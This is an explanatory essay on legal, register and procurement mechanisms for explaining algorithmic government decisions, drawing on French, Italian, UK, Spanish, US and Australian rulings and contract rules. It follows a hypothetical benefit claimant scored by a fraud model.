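In decision 2018-765 DC (June 2018), France's Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let authorities base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. It upheld the law because of the conditions it contained. Each decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the authority must disclose the algorithm's main characteristics on request. If the authority cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not use that algorithm as the sole basis of a decision. Anyone affected can appeal to the authority, which must then decide again without relying only on the algorithm. The law also prohibits decisions based solely on an algorithm that processes sensitive data.

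The Council added that the authority must have enough mastery of the algorithm, and of any changes to it, to explain to the person in detail and in an intelligible form how it was applied to them. An authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

The ban covers a model that keeps adjusting itself to new cases while it decides them, not all machine learning. Developers usually train a model once, freeze it and release a new version later, and an authority can test and approve each version. But approval may not be enough for a frozen model as complex as the one that scored Walsh, because the authority must still be able to explain in detail how the model handled her case. Under the French rule, an authority that cannot explain what its system did to a person does not control the system well enough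 to let it decide alone.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, reached a similar position in disputes over teaching posts. A 2015 recruitment scheme had used an algorithm to assign thousands of teachers, and some ended up in distant provinces, at types of school where they had never taught, while lower-ranked colleagues got their preferred posts. In ruling 2270 of April 2019, the Council held that an algorithm must be "knowable" in every respect, including who wrote it, how they developed it, what priorities it applies and which data it treats as relevant. It also held that the authority must translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, in terms that citizens and judges can follow. Nobody could understand how the scheme had assigned the posts, and the Council treated that as enough to invalidate the procedure.

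Ruling 8472 followed in December 2019 and set out three principles. The algorithm must be knowable, a human must be able to check and overrule its result, and it must not discriminate. The Council also rejected the suppliers' confidentiality as a defence, reasoning that companies that provide tools for exercising public power accept the transparency that comes with it. The CJEU's later approach favours suppliers more, because a court weighs their secrets against the person's interest in each case.

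The Italian test fits rule-based systems best. The teachers' algorithm was supposed to carry out rules on ranking and preference, so there was a legal rule to translate it back into. Walsh's model doesn't carry out a legal rule. No statute links moving house to hidden income, and an accurate translation of her score would be that claims with similar data had often contained overpayments. The Council of State would be unlikely to accept that as the legal rule behind a debt.

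### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended its version. On 5 February 2026, new Articles 22A to 22D replaced the old Article 22. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Solely automated decisions that use other data were generally prohibited under the old article but are now allowed, subject to safeguards.

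The safeguards in Article 22C give people the right to receive information about a significant automated decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets a minister make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. The minister can therefore widen or narrow the scheme without a new Act of Parliament.

When the involvement is meaningful, the safeguards do not apply. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older rule of public law then becomes important. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, a newly elected council decided a few months before the school year to keep its grammar schools, which selected their pupils. The education secretary thought there was too little time to run the selection, since teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered the council to go ahead with its predecessor's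 plan for comprehensive schools. The education secretary lost the case. Lord Diplock reasoned that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

When officials use a model, the duty would oblige them to inquire into the system as well as the case. Huq argues that an authority relying substantially on a system's recommendation needs to know whether the system is reliable and suitable for the task. Walsh's agency, for example, might have to find out how often its "two employers" are one employer recorded twice.

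The difficulty is that courts leave it mainly to the authority to decide how far to inquire, and intervene only where no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Showing that a further check would have been sensible is not sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig has suggested more searching review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because heavy reliance on a system makes information about its reliability central to a rational decision. That is a plausible extension of *Tameside*, but still only an argument. The duty to inquire gives a claimant grounds to challenge a decision in court, usually with a lawyer's help, but it does not entitle anyone to an explanation.

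### When an official signs what a model recommends

Walsh's caseworker read a score and a list of factors, then signed a letter. Most of what Walsh could demand depends on what the caseworker did between reading and signing. In the clearest cases, the official either establishes the facts independently or signs without checking anything.

| Rule | Official establishes the facts | Official only signs |
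|---|---|---|
| Ordinary duty to give reasons, where the law imposes one | Applies | Applies |
| Access to one's own data (GDPR and UK GDPR) | Applies | Applies |
| GDPR Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Fall away | Apply |
| AI Act Article 86 | Doubtful, since the decision may not rest on the output | Applies, subject to the disputed dates |
| French limits on algorithms as the sole basis | Fall away | Apply, if a court looks past the signature |
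| Italian requirement that the algorithm be knowable | Applies if the algorithm shaped the decision | Applies, and the lack of a real human check is itself a defect |
| UK Article 22C safeguards | Fall away | Apply |
| *Tameside* duty to inquire | Applies, and the authority has probably met it | Applies, and a breach is more likely |

Walsh's case lies between the two columns. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, which the CJEU cited in CK's case, token human involvement does not count, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. Walsh's caseworker may have had both, but had thirty other files to close and never asked for a payslip.

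The agency's best argument under the GDPR is that it used the score only to open the file and based the debt on the tax data. That would be a strong argument if the caseworker had phoned the hotel. But the caseworker took the discrepancy from the list that software had produced to explain the score, and added nothing to it. Walsh could reply that the agency drew strongly on the score, as the banks did in *SCHUFA*.

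A court might still hesitate, because the facts of *SCHUFA* were different. The bank there could not explain a score that another company had computed, so a narrow reading of Article 22 would have left nobody who owed an explanation. Walsh's agency holds both the score and the file. But the danger of evasion is the same, because an agency could escape Article 22 by hiring people to click "confirm". Agencies have an incentive to do this. A hurried reviewer costs little and may correct few errors, but having one can remove the right to an explanation of the logic and, in the UK, all four safeguards.

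*Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI*, by the British legal charity Public Law Project, recommends closing this gap by requiring authorities to tell people about a tool and explain what it contributed, even when it only supported an official's decision. Article 86 partly closes the gap because it covers decisions that officials make on the basis of a tool's output, but people have to ask for the explanation.

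French law goes further. Since 2017, under rules separate from those on fully automated decisions, authorities have had to say when an algorithm contributed to a decision about an individual. On request, they must also state how much it contributed, which data it processed and where the data came from, and which parameters and weights it applied to the person's situation. These duties apply even if an official signed the decision, although an authority can withhold details that would hamper the search for offences. An agency investigating benefit fraud would probably invoke that exception.

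The simplest right, access to her own data, would have helped Walsh most. The CJEU distinguished this access, which lets people check that the data behind a decision are correct, from an explanation of the decision. The right of access applies whether or not a human took part in the decision. Unless a specific exemption applied, Walsh could ask for everything the agency held on her, including the score of 83, and find the hotel listed twice under two company names. She could then demand a correction. However, the GDPR normally gives an agency a month to answer such a request, and Walsh's letter gave her 28 days to pay.

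## What public registers and source code reveal

A copy of her own file would help only Walsh. Other claimants may have repaid debts that came from the same kind of duplicated record, and a journalist or a member of parliament has no file to ask for. They need information about the system itself, such as what it is for, what data it uses and how often it gets things wrong.

Governments mostly disclose information about their systems through registers, where public bodies describe the systems in their own words. Occasionally an outsider gains access to the software itself. A Spanish foundation won that right in court in 2025, after seven years.

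### Registers and inventories

The UK published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. Public bodies fill in a template for each tool, and a website holds the completed entries. Each entry opens with a short description in plain language and a contact address. A longer part names the tool's owner and any supplier, and covers why the body wanted the tool, how officials use its output, how people can appeal, what data and type of model the tool uses, and what risks the body found.

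According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reporting became mandatory in 2025 for central departments and the public bodies attached to them. By the end of that year, the departments had met a target of publishing records for every relevant tool they had identified as of March. The target did not cover the attached bodies. The article gives a total of 125 records.

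The other three schemes differ in who has to file and what they may leave out.

| Scheme | Who files | What an entry contains | What stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK recording standard | Central departments and attached bodies | Purpose, owner, human role, appeals, data, type of model, risks | Tools of local councils, unless they volunteer; sensitive details |
| Dutch algorithm register | Any public body, voluntarily | Purpose, impact, legal basis, human role, data, supplier | Whatever a body chooses not to file |
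| US federal AI inventories | Federal agencies, every year | Purpose, output, stage of development, whether the use is high-impact and, if so, which risk checks the agency has done | Defense and intelligence uses; state and local government; software that is not AI |
| EU database for high-risk systems | Providers, and public authorities that use the systems | Purpose, inputs, basic logic, summaries of impact assessments | Rule-based software; policing, migration and border systems, which go in a closed section |

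The Dutch register had more than a thousand entries by late 2025, many of them from municipalities. US agencies listed more than 1,700 AI uses for 2024, including chatbots and transcription tools for their own staff. Even a large register can be incomplete. When the Netherlands Court of Audit asked central government bodies in 2024 which AI systems they had, they reported 433, and only about 5% of those were in the Dutch register.

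The sections of the AI Act that the EU postponed do not include the duty to register or Article 86, so the dates for both are disputed. The database is unlikely to be complete before December 2027.

Nayyar, Sengupta and Venturini compared 27 transparency initiatives in *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool*, written for a UNESCO network of civil society groups and universities. They write that broad exceptions in information and privacy laws make it easy to refuse requests, and that the authorities in charge often lack the mandate or resources to monitor how states use AI. Their template also covers systems that governments have abandoned, so that others can avoid the same failures.

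How much a register entry reveals depends on how candid the agency writing it is. An honest entry for Robodebt would have said that the system divided a year's income by 26, and a welfare lawyer could have spotted the problem at once. An entry saying that the system "compares tax records with reported income" would also have been true, but would have told readers little. The proposal that went to cabinet left out the averaging, so a public register entry might well have done the same.

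### What 23 Australian agencies published

Australian federal agencies must publish information about their functions and decision-making powers on their websites. The Information Commissioner reviewed those websites in October 2025 and found that only four of the 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions disclosed that they do so. All 23 had met the basic duty to publish, according to the law firm Holding Redlich's summary, *Automated decision‑making and public reporting* (2026). Another 39% of the 23 referred to automation without confirming that they used it, and 43% did not mention it. None had published a policy on when and how it automates decisions.

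An agency may have the power to automate decisions and never use it, so these figures don't show that the 19 agencies were hiding automated systems. But a member of the public could not tell which agencies used that power, and neither could the Commissioner from the websites alone. The Commissioner recommended that agencies publish a policy on automation and a list of the decisions they automate, with examples.

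From 10 December 2026, a stricter duty will apply to organisations covered by Australia's privacy principles, including most federal agencies. Their privacy policies will have to disclose any computer program that makes or "substantially shapes" decisions with significant effects on people, including the types of decision and personal information involved. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) issued guidance in September, in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026).

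The duty applies to any computer program, so an agency can't avoid it by pointing out that its system is rule-based. The words "substantially shapes" should also cover many systems whose results an official signs. Walsh's agency would probably have to disclose that it uses tax records to choose claims for investigation, though it could argue that opening a file does not significantly affect anyone. The duty, as Holding Redlich describes it, does not cover error rates or the factors that raise a score.

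### BOSCO

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills, the *bono social*. Since late 2017 electricity companies have checked applicants with BOSCO, a program run by the government. An employee enters the household's details, and BOSCO checks them against official records and shows whether the applicant meets the requirements. The company must follow the result. BOSCO gives a reason only if it can't complete the check.

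BOSCO is a rule-based system whose rules come from published regulations. MITECO, the ministry responsible, says in its FAQ (*Preguntas frecuentes*) that a household can qualify through a low income, a large-family certificate, or minimum pensions for retirement or disability.

Civio, a foundation that monitors Spanish public institutions, had built a simpler eligibility checker with the competition regulator. Its *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports dozens of calls from people whom BOSCO had wrongly turned down. Only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount, while the previous government had expected 2.5 million. Civio blames the software, a complicated application process and poor information, so the shortfall does not measure BOSCO's errors alone.

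In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code, and any other document showing how it worked. The ministry did not answer, and in February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered it to release everything except the code, which the council considered protected by copyright.

Civio then received a functional analysis, which describes what the program does, and a set of test cases showing how it should treat each type of applicant. Civio found from these documents that BOSCO was rejecting eligible people. It later told the courts that the program refused widows the discount and asked large families for a consent that the rules did not mention. Civio wanted the code to check for other errors.

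A judge dismissed Civio's case in 2021, reasoning that the two documents already showed how BOSCO worked and whether it worked correctly. The judge added that when BOSCO could not complete a check, the applicant was asked for documents, not refused. But the ministerial order, in the version the Supreme Court later quoted, requires the company to reject the application in that situation. The National High Court upheld the dismissal in April 2024.

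Spain's Supreme Court reversed both rulings on 11 September 2025, in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*. It held that the ministry's description of the program was not enough, because nobody could use it to check in detail whether the program's instructions matched the law. It gave weight to the fact that applicants get no reasons, that one error in the program affects everyone in the same position, and that no independent authority supervises such software. The court recorded the errors Civio alleged but did not rule on whether they had occurred.

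The court's point about descriptions is sound. A functional analysis describes what programmers meant to build, and test cases cover only the situations that somebody thought of, so an error made while writing the code might appear in neither. Such documents are still worth having, as Civio's first discoveries show.

### Copyright and security

The government's main defences were copyright and public security. Civio had argued that BOSCO amounted to an official rule or act, which Spanish copyright law does not protect. The court disagreed and treated BOSCO as an ordinary copyrighted program, but held that copyright could justify a refusal only if the harm from disclosure outweighed the public interest. Copyright mainly lets creators recover their investment, and that purpose is much weaker when the state has written a program for public use and has no plans to sell it. The ruling therefore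 leaves more room to argue for withholding code that a private supplier owns.

A government IT official warned that attackers could study the code for unknown flaws and use them to reach connected tax and social security databases. The official thought attackers might also learn who had a disability or had suffered gender violence, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The National Cryptologic Centre advised that revealing any program's source code makes its vulnerabilities more severe.

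The Tribunal Supremo accepted that disclosing the code carried a security risk, but it rejected the government's security argument largely because the government had described a general danger rather than a specific one. The same risk exists for every program, so treating it as decisive would have kept all government source code secret, and the legislature had created no such exemption. The court noted that the code contains no applicants' data and that Spain had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app. It added that outside scrutiny can also reveal flaws early, but called this benefit as hypothetical as the danger.

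The judgment is narrower than the account in Civio (2025), which presents it as applying to any algorithm that public administrations use and that affects citizens. The court held that transparency may "sometimes" require access to source code, which leaves courts to weigh the interests in each case. It granted access to Civio but did not order the government to publish anything. It also suggested conditions that could protect the state's copyright, such as a ban on redistributing the code or a duty of confidentiality.

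By the end of 2025 the government still had not delivered the source code, and Civio planned to spend part of 2026 enforcing the ruling. The case file in Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* includes the functional analysis, the test cases and the judgment, but not the code. Civio has also made an English translation of the ruling available, announced in *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard*, so campaigners and courts elsewhere can read the reasoning.

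### The same ruling for a trained model

Suppose Walsh's agency lost a similar case and handed over its source code. An auditor would find one program that trains the model on past claims and another that scores new ones. Neither would contain the rule that gave Walsh an 83, because training produces that rule and stores it in a separate file of numbers, usually called weights. For a model made of decision trees, the file records the test at each branch and how much each result adds to the score.

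The Spanish judgment does not settle whether an agency would have to release that file. It defines an algorithm as a chain of preset instructions, which fits BOSCO well but a trained model poorly. It also justifies access as a way of checking the program against the legal rules it must apply. BOSCO's code can be checked against a decree, but no law sets how many points an undeclared employer should add to a fraud score. A court could still extend the reasoning to weights, since an auditor can't check a trained model without them.

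The auditor could use the weights to run the model on invented claims. Changing Walsh's record from two employers to one would show how much a second employer affects the model's output. It would not show that the tax office sometimes records one job twice, so the auditor also needs the data. The auditor must also know how investigators chose the past cases, because a model can learn their habits along with the signs of overpayment.

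The auditor also needs the threshold. Walsh's agency investigates the 400 highest-scoring claims each month, so the threshold depends on its staffing and on the other claims' scores. The agency would investigate a claim that scores 83 if the 400th-highest score is 80, but not if it is 85.

The last requirement is a record of outcomes by group. Suppose 100 of the 400 investigated claimants are seasonal workers, and investigators find overpayments in 20 of their cases and in 150 of the other 300. Then 80% of the seasonal workers went through an investigation that found no overpayment, compared with 50% of the others. An auditor could not learn this from the source code. These figures also leave out the claims that nobody investigated, and the agency would have to check some of those at random to learn about them.

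Suing for source code can also take years. Civio asked in 2018 for the version of BOSCO then in use and won seven years later. An agency that retrained its model every year would have replaced the disputed version several times by then. For trained models, requiring agencies to keep each version and publish results regularly may be more useful than a right to sue for the code.

### Gaming, personal data and supervised access

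Disclosing how BOSCO works would do little to help applicants cheat, a risk agencies often cite when they object to disclosure. The eligibility rules are already public, and the program checks applicants' claims against official records. The government also wants people to read the rules and use them to apply correctly.

It is much stronger for a model that selects cases to investigate. Suppose the model ignores any gap of less than $200 between the income a person reports each fortnight and the income in the tax data. A claimant who learned this could hide $199 a fortnight, or $5,174 a year. Exact weights and thresholds are therefore the riskiest things to publish. But the agency could publish its error rates, its results by group and the types of data it uses without helping anyone stay below the cut-off. It could also investigate some claims at random, so that a low score never rules out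 an investigation. Those checks would supply the missing figures on claims the model does not select.

Publishing a trained model also raises a privacy problem, because the model is built from personal records and may retain traces of them, whereas BOSCO's code can be separated from the records it processes. Some types of model store past cases, and a very detailed decision tree can have a branch that fits only one person. An agency would need to check for such traces before publishing a model's weights, and it could rarely publish the training data.

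One answer is partial access. When a legal limit covers only part of a document, Spanish law requires the authority to release the rest, and Civio had asked, as a fallback, for only the part of the code that makes the decision. Partial access works for a program whose eligibility rules are in identifiable lines, but an auditor would learn almost nothing from a few branches of a model with several hundred decision trees.

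Supervised access suits trained models better. An agency could let auditors or researchers run the complete model on its own computers, with the real data, and take away only their results. It could also open a model to selected outsiders, as Amsterdam did for journalists. The public would then depend on people it did not choose, so the agency should not pick only friendly ones. Confidentiality terms matter just as much. If they covered the findings as well as the model, an auditor who discovered that the agency was counting one employer twice could not tell Walsh.

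## Trade secrets, contracts and the pressure of the market

An agency can let auditors run a model only if it has the model. Suppose Walsh's agency had instead bought its scores from a company that serves thirty benefits agencies. Each month the agency would send the company its claim records and get back a score and a short list of factors for each claim. The company would keep the decision trees, the training data and the records of how developers built the model. The agency could still give Walsh her file and the legal grounds for the debt, but it could not tell anyone how the model produced the score unless the contract obliged the company to help.

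### Why suppliers keep secrets

A supplier spends most of its money before the first sale. Suppose the company spent $10 million on its model and charges each of the thirty agencies $500,000 a year. If it published the model, a rival could sell the same scores for little more than the cost of running the computers. Secrecy protects that investment, but it can also hide weak testing, and a buyer who has never examined the model cannot tell whether it was tested well.

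Selling one product to many buyers also discourages suppliers from building good explanations. Suppose it would cost $1.2 million to add a tool that explains each score accurately to the claimant. If only one agency asked for it, the company would have to spend more than two years of that agency's fees. If all thirty asked, the cost would be $40,000 per agency. But claimants would benefit most, and they aren't the company's customers, so no agency has much reason to ask first.

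Agencies have the most bargaining power before they sign, when they can make access to the model a condition of sale. Once staff have reorganised their work around a product, leaving is expensive and the supplier knows it. A contract can let the agency and its auditors inspect the model in confidence, without making it public. In the EU, a court or data protection authority can now weigh a supplier's trade secrets against the affected person's interests, so suppliers can rely less on secrecy than before.

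### Four cases about secret formulas

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk assessment tool sold by Northpointe, rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing Loomis to six years in prison. Northpointe would not disclose how COMPAS weighed its inputs, and Loomis argued that he therefore could not check whether the judge had relied on accurate information.

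In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and records that went into his COMPAS scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. Such a check could have revealed a wrong arrest date, but not a mistake in the formula. The court held that a judge may consider the scores but may not use them to decide whether somebody goes to prison or for how long. It also required future reports to carry written warnings, including one that the company keeps secret how COMPAS weighs the factors. A judge who reads that warning still doesn't know whether to discount the score slightly or ignore it.

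The Houston teachers got further, because they could lose their jobs over their scores. The contractor, SAS, estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results and kept its software secret even from the school district, which did not check the scores. The district had told teachers that it could not correct one score alone, since a new analysis might change everyone else's. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the judge dismissed every claim except the due process claim described earlier, and did not think the teachers were entitled to SAS's secrets. In the judge's view, if secret scoring denied them due process, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The parties settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify.

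Idaho used its own formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When many budgets fell sharply and recipients asked why, the state answered that the formula was a trade secret. The recipients sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the state had to disclose the formula. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, whose lawyers represented the recipients, the state had thrown out two-thirds of its historical records because of errors and built the formula on the rest. In 2016 a federal court held that the budgets were arbitrary and violated due process, and ordered the state to fix the formula and test it regularly.

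In the last case, South Wales Police relied on the word of its supplier, NEC, whose software it used to scan faces in public and compare them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who believed the cameras had scanned him twice in Cardiff, took the force to court. British public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their actions might discriminate. NEC treated its training data as commercially confidential, so the police could not check whether the data represented women and ethnic minorities adequately.

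In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached this duty because it had never tried to find out, itself or through an independent expert, whether the software had an unacceptable bias. The court understood why NEC wanted confidentiality, but said the police could not delegate the duty. It did not find that the software was biased. It also ruled against the force because police rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and the force's data protection assessment was deficient. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory measured the error rates of a later version of the software for different groups, which did not require seeing how the model works.

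No court in these cases ordered a commercial supplier to publish its model. In Houston and South Wales, the public bodies that had bought the secret products faced the legal trouble. An agency should therefore consider the legal risk of accepting a supplier's secrecy before it signs a contract.

### What agencies had on file

For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed 42 open-records requests in 23 states to test how much American public bodies could disclose about the predictive models they used. The requests covered six programs from for-profit companies, nonprofits and academic partnerships. Brauneis and Goodman wanted to learn what policy choices each program contained and judge whether it was useful and fair.

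In almost every case they got too little to do so. The exception was Allegheny County, which supplied its child welfare algorithm and substantial detail about its development. The county had commissioned it from university researchers and owns it.

Brauneis and Goodman found that suppliers' trade-secret claims were often too broad, but a bigger obstacle was that many public bodies had no useful records. These bodies had not written down what they wanted the model to achieve or how they had checked it, and they had not obtained this information from the supplier. Defeating a trade-secret claim in court would have achieved little there. A contract therefore has to require the supplier to produce documents and give them to the agency, and allow the agency to release them.

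### What procurement rules make suppliers disclose

Governments have written several sets of rules and model contract terms to address this. These differ most in whether they require a supplier to help explain an individual result.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What the supplier discloses | Explanation of an individual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-22 | Applies to federal contracts awarded or renewed after 1 October 2025 | What the agency needs to test and monitor the system | Not required |
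| US guidance of December 2025 | Applies to federal purchases of language models | Usage policy, general documents about the model, user guides | Not required |
| General Services Administration (GSA) clause | Mandatory in new contracts it covers since 19 October 2026; formal rulemaking to follow | Documents and test methods on request, harmful changes, recorded steps | A summary of steps only |
| California executive order | Directs state agencies to propose certifications | The company's policies and safeguards | Not required |
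| EU model clauses | Voluntary; updated in March 2025 | Technical documentation, and help in understanding the system | Required |
| IEEE 3119 | Voluntary standard, published in 2025 | Answers to the questions the buyer chooses to ask | Only if the buyer asks |

M-25-22, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, covers machine learning of every kind, including a model like the one that scored Walsh. According to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025), by the law firm Wiley, it emphasises both testing a model before awarding a contract and securing rights to test and monitor it afterwards. It also recommends terms against lock-in, where leaving a supplier is so costly that the agency has to stay. Testing and monitoring help an agency find out how well a model works, but none of the duties Wiley describes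 requires a supplier to explain why the model produced a particular result.

OMB's December 2025 guidance carries out a presidential order against buying language models with what the order calls ideological bias. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the guidance as imposing transparency, documentation and disclosure obligations on contractors. The main document is usually a model card or system card, which describes a model's training, test results and known limits. A card can help an agency choose between products, but it is the same for every customer and contains nothing about any claimant's case.

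The GSA, which runs contracts that other federal agencies buy through, has the most detailed terms. They went through two drafts, and the changes show what suppliers resisted. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered AI in general. It would have required contractors to provide, on request, existing documentation of a system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters". A system that worked in several steps would have had to summarise them and explain why it sent a task to one model and not another.

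In June the GSA narrowed the clause to language models that process government data. The new draft also stated that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, which Crowell reads as a direct response to industry's concerns. Contractors would have 120 days after starting work to disclose the systems they used, instead of the 30 days after award in the March draft, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026).

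According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final text applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agentic system or another product in which a language model is a material feature. If Walsh's agency were American and bought its software through the GSA, the clause would cover the model that drafted her letter but not the one that gave her a score of 83. The March draft would probably have covered both.

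For systems that work in steps, the supplier must provide a summary of the actions, choices of model and sources that the system recorded. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) quotes the clause's caveat that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The caveat is useful because it discourages officials from treating a log as a reason. The log is still useful for checking what the system did. It would show, for example, if the drafting model had looked up the tax record but not Walsh's employment history.

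Contractors must also supply documents and testing methods related to "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the final clause no longer lists the principles (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety. It may also test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation thinks an agency could use that phrase to reject a supplier over content it dislikes.

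In March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies to recommend certifications in which suppliers would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The explanations would cover the supplier's policies, and a product can still make mistakes even if those policies are excellent.

The EU model clauses come closest to what Walsh would need. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission drafted them, building on terms written by Amsterdam. If the agency asks, the supplier must help it explain to affected people how the system reached a particular result, including the key factors and the changes to the input that would have led to a different result. A European agency has a strong reason to insist on this, because the GDPR can require it to give explanations that only the supplier can produce. But the clauses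 are binding only once a buyer puts them in a contract.

IEEE 3119, a standard published by an engineering association, sets out a process for buying such systems, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. It helps buyers decide what to ask suppliers, which addresses the lack of records that Brauneis and Goodman found. But a buyer without the expertise to judge the answers could follow every step and still end up with a poor model.

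### When the supplier changes the model

Agencies usually use a language model that runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can replace the model. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one version of its Claude Sonnet model on 30 November. Zava notes that OpenAI had scheduled its Evals testing tools to shut down on the same day. A customer that relied on those tools would have had to rebuild its tests just when it needed them to check a new model.

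Suppose Walsh's agency keeps 200 old cases for testing the model that drafts its letters. In 6 of the 200 letters, the current model leaves out a fact the claimant could dispute, and its replacement does so in 20. With a month's notice, the agency could compare the two and reject the new model or change its instructions. If it learned of the change only afterward, it would already have sent the worse letters.

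The final GSA clause requires contractors to make reasonable efforts to give the government access to both the old and new models before a switch, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Contractors must also report any change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes outputs less accurate. They have seven days after identifying the change to report it, so the government may already be using the changed model when the report arrives. When another company decides when to retire a model, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and try to arrange access to the successor.

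Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may also suspend use of a language model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. Either version lets an agency suspend a model, but in practice it can do so only if its staff can still do the work another way.

Model changes also complicate appeals. If Walsh's appeal comes up a year later, the model that drafted her letter may no longer exist, and the agency never had a copy to keep. It should therefore save the exact input, the output and the version number for every case. Under the GSA clause, when a contract ends, the supplier must delete government data and anything built specially for the government, including fine-tuned weights and backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects claimants' privacy, but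 it could destroy evidence in open appeals if no official remembers to give that direction.

An agency can avoid forced changes by running a model with public weights on its own computers. It can then freeze the version it tested and keep it for as long as appeals last, but it also takes on the costs of security and maintenance.

### Partnerships and dependence

Contract terms help only when the government makes an ordinary purchase. Privacy International, a campaign group, reports in *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026) that the UK's technology department describes its dealings with AI companies as "collaborations" rather than procurement. The government has a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and a deal with OpenAI, both meant to improve public services. The department explains that it intends to develop and scale up the tools, not use them off the shelf.

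That answer is partly convincing, since the British government has built several tools itself, including Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations. But Consult runs on an OpenAI model, so part of the tool is still secret even though the government built it in-house. Privacy International is mainly concerned with how such models use personal data. A partnership agreement needs the same terms on testing, records and model changes as a purchase contract.

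Open Rights Group's *MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026) argues that departments buy AI with too little scrutiny and risk locking themselves into a few large American suppliers. It puts British public spending on AI at a reported £3.35 billion across about 1,500 contracts. Those figures don't measure how many of the contracts leave a department unable to explain its decisions.

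The government justifies the spending on the grounds that AI could save at least £45 billion a year. Open Rights Group calls such claims unproven and argues that errors, lawsuits and human oversight could use up the savings. Even if the savings are real, they don't address the complaint about secrecy. The register described earlier addresses it better, but does not give departments any information that a supplier has withheld.

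### Does the market reward explainability?

There is only scattered evidence that explainability features prominently in government tenders and sales, that suppliers compete on it, or that insurers charge less to cover explainable systems. These are the signs to expect if governments will pay for AI they can understand, as companies that sell explanation software often say customers will.

Price gets much more attention. When the GSA extended its bulk deal with Anthropic in October 2026, the headline terms were a 40% discount on usage and no minimum purchase (Wilkinson 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). In 2025, several companies offered agencies their chatbots for a dollar or less. Suppliers that offer such prices probably hope agencies will come to depend on their products. But these deals are for general office tools, and a buyer choosing a model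 to score benefit claims might care more about explanations.

Suppliers' responses to the GSA clause are mixed evidence on whether explainability wins them contracts. Palantir asked the agency to withdraw the rule. But *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the "unbiased AI principles" among the industry's main objections, and neither concerns explanations of outputs. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the revised draft's protection of contractors' intellectual property and asked for lighter compliance burdens. The companies protected their secrets and sought less compliance work, as businesses usually do. If explainability were winning them contracts, at least some would have had reason to ask for stricter requirements that their rivals could not meet.

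The final clause gives developers a small incentive to publish more about their models, though not to make them easier to understand. Prime contractors need not pass down its foreign-control requirements for a fully open model, meaning one whose developers have published its architecture, weights, code and data. Publishing only the weights does not qualify a model for this exception.

Insurers have started to treat opacity as a reason to limit AI cover. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, and an executive at another insurer called language models too much of a black box. But specialist AI cover mostly depends on measured performance. One policy offered through Lloyd's of London since 2025 can pay out when a model's performance falls far below its original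 level. An insurer can price that risk from test results and would gain little from an explanation of each output.

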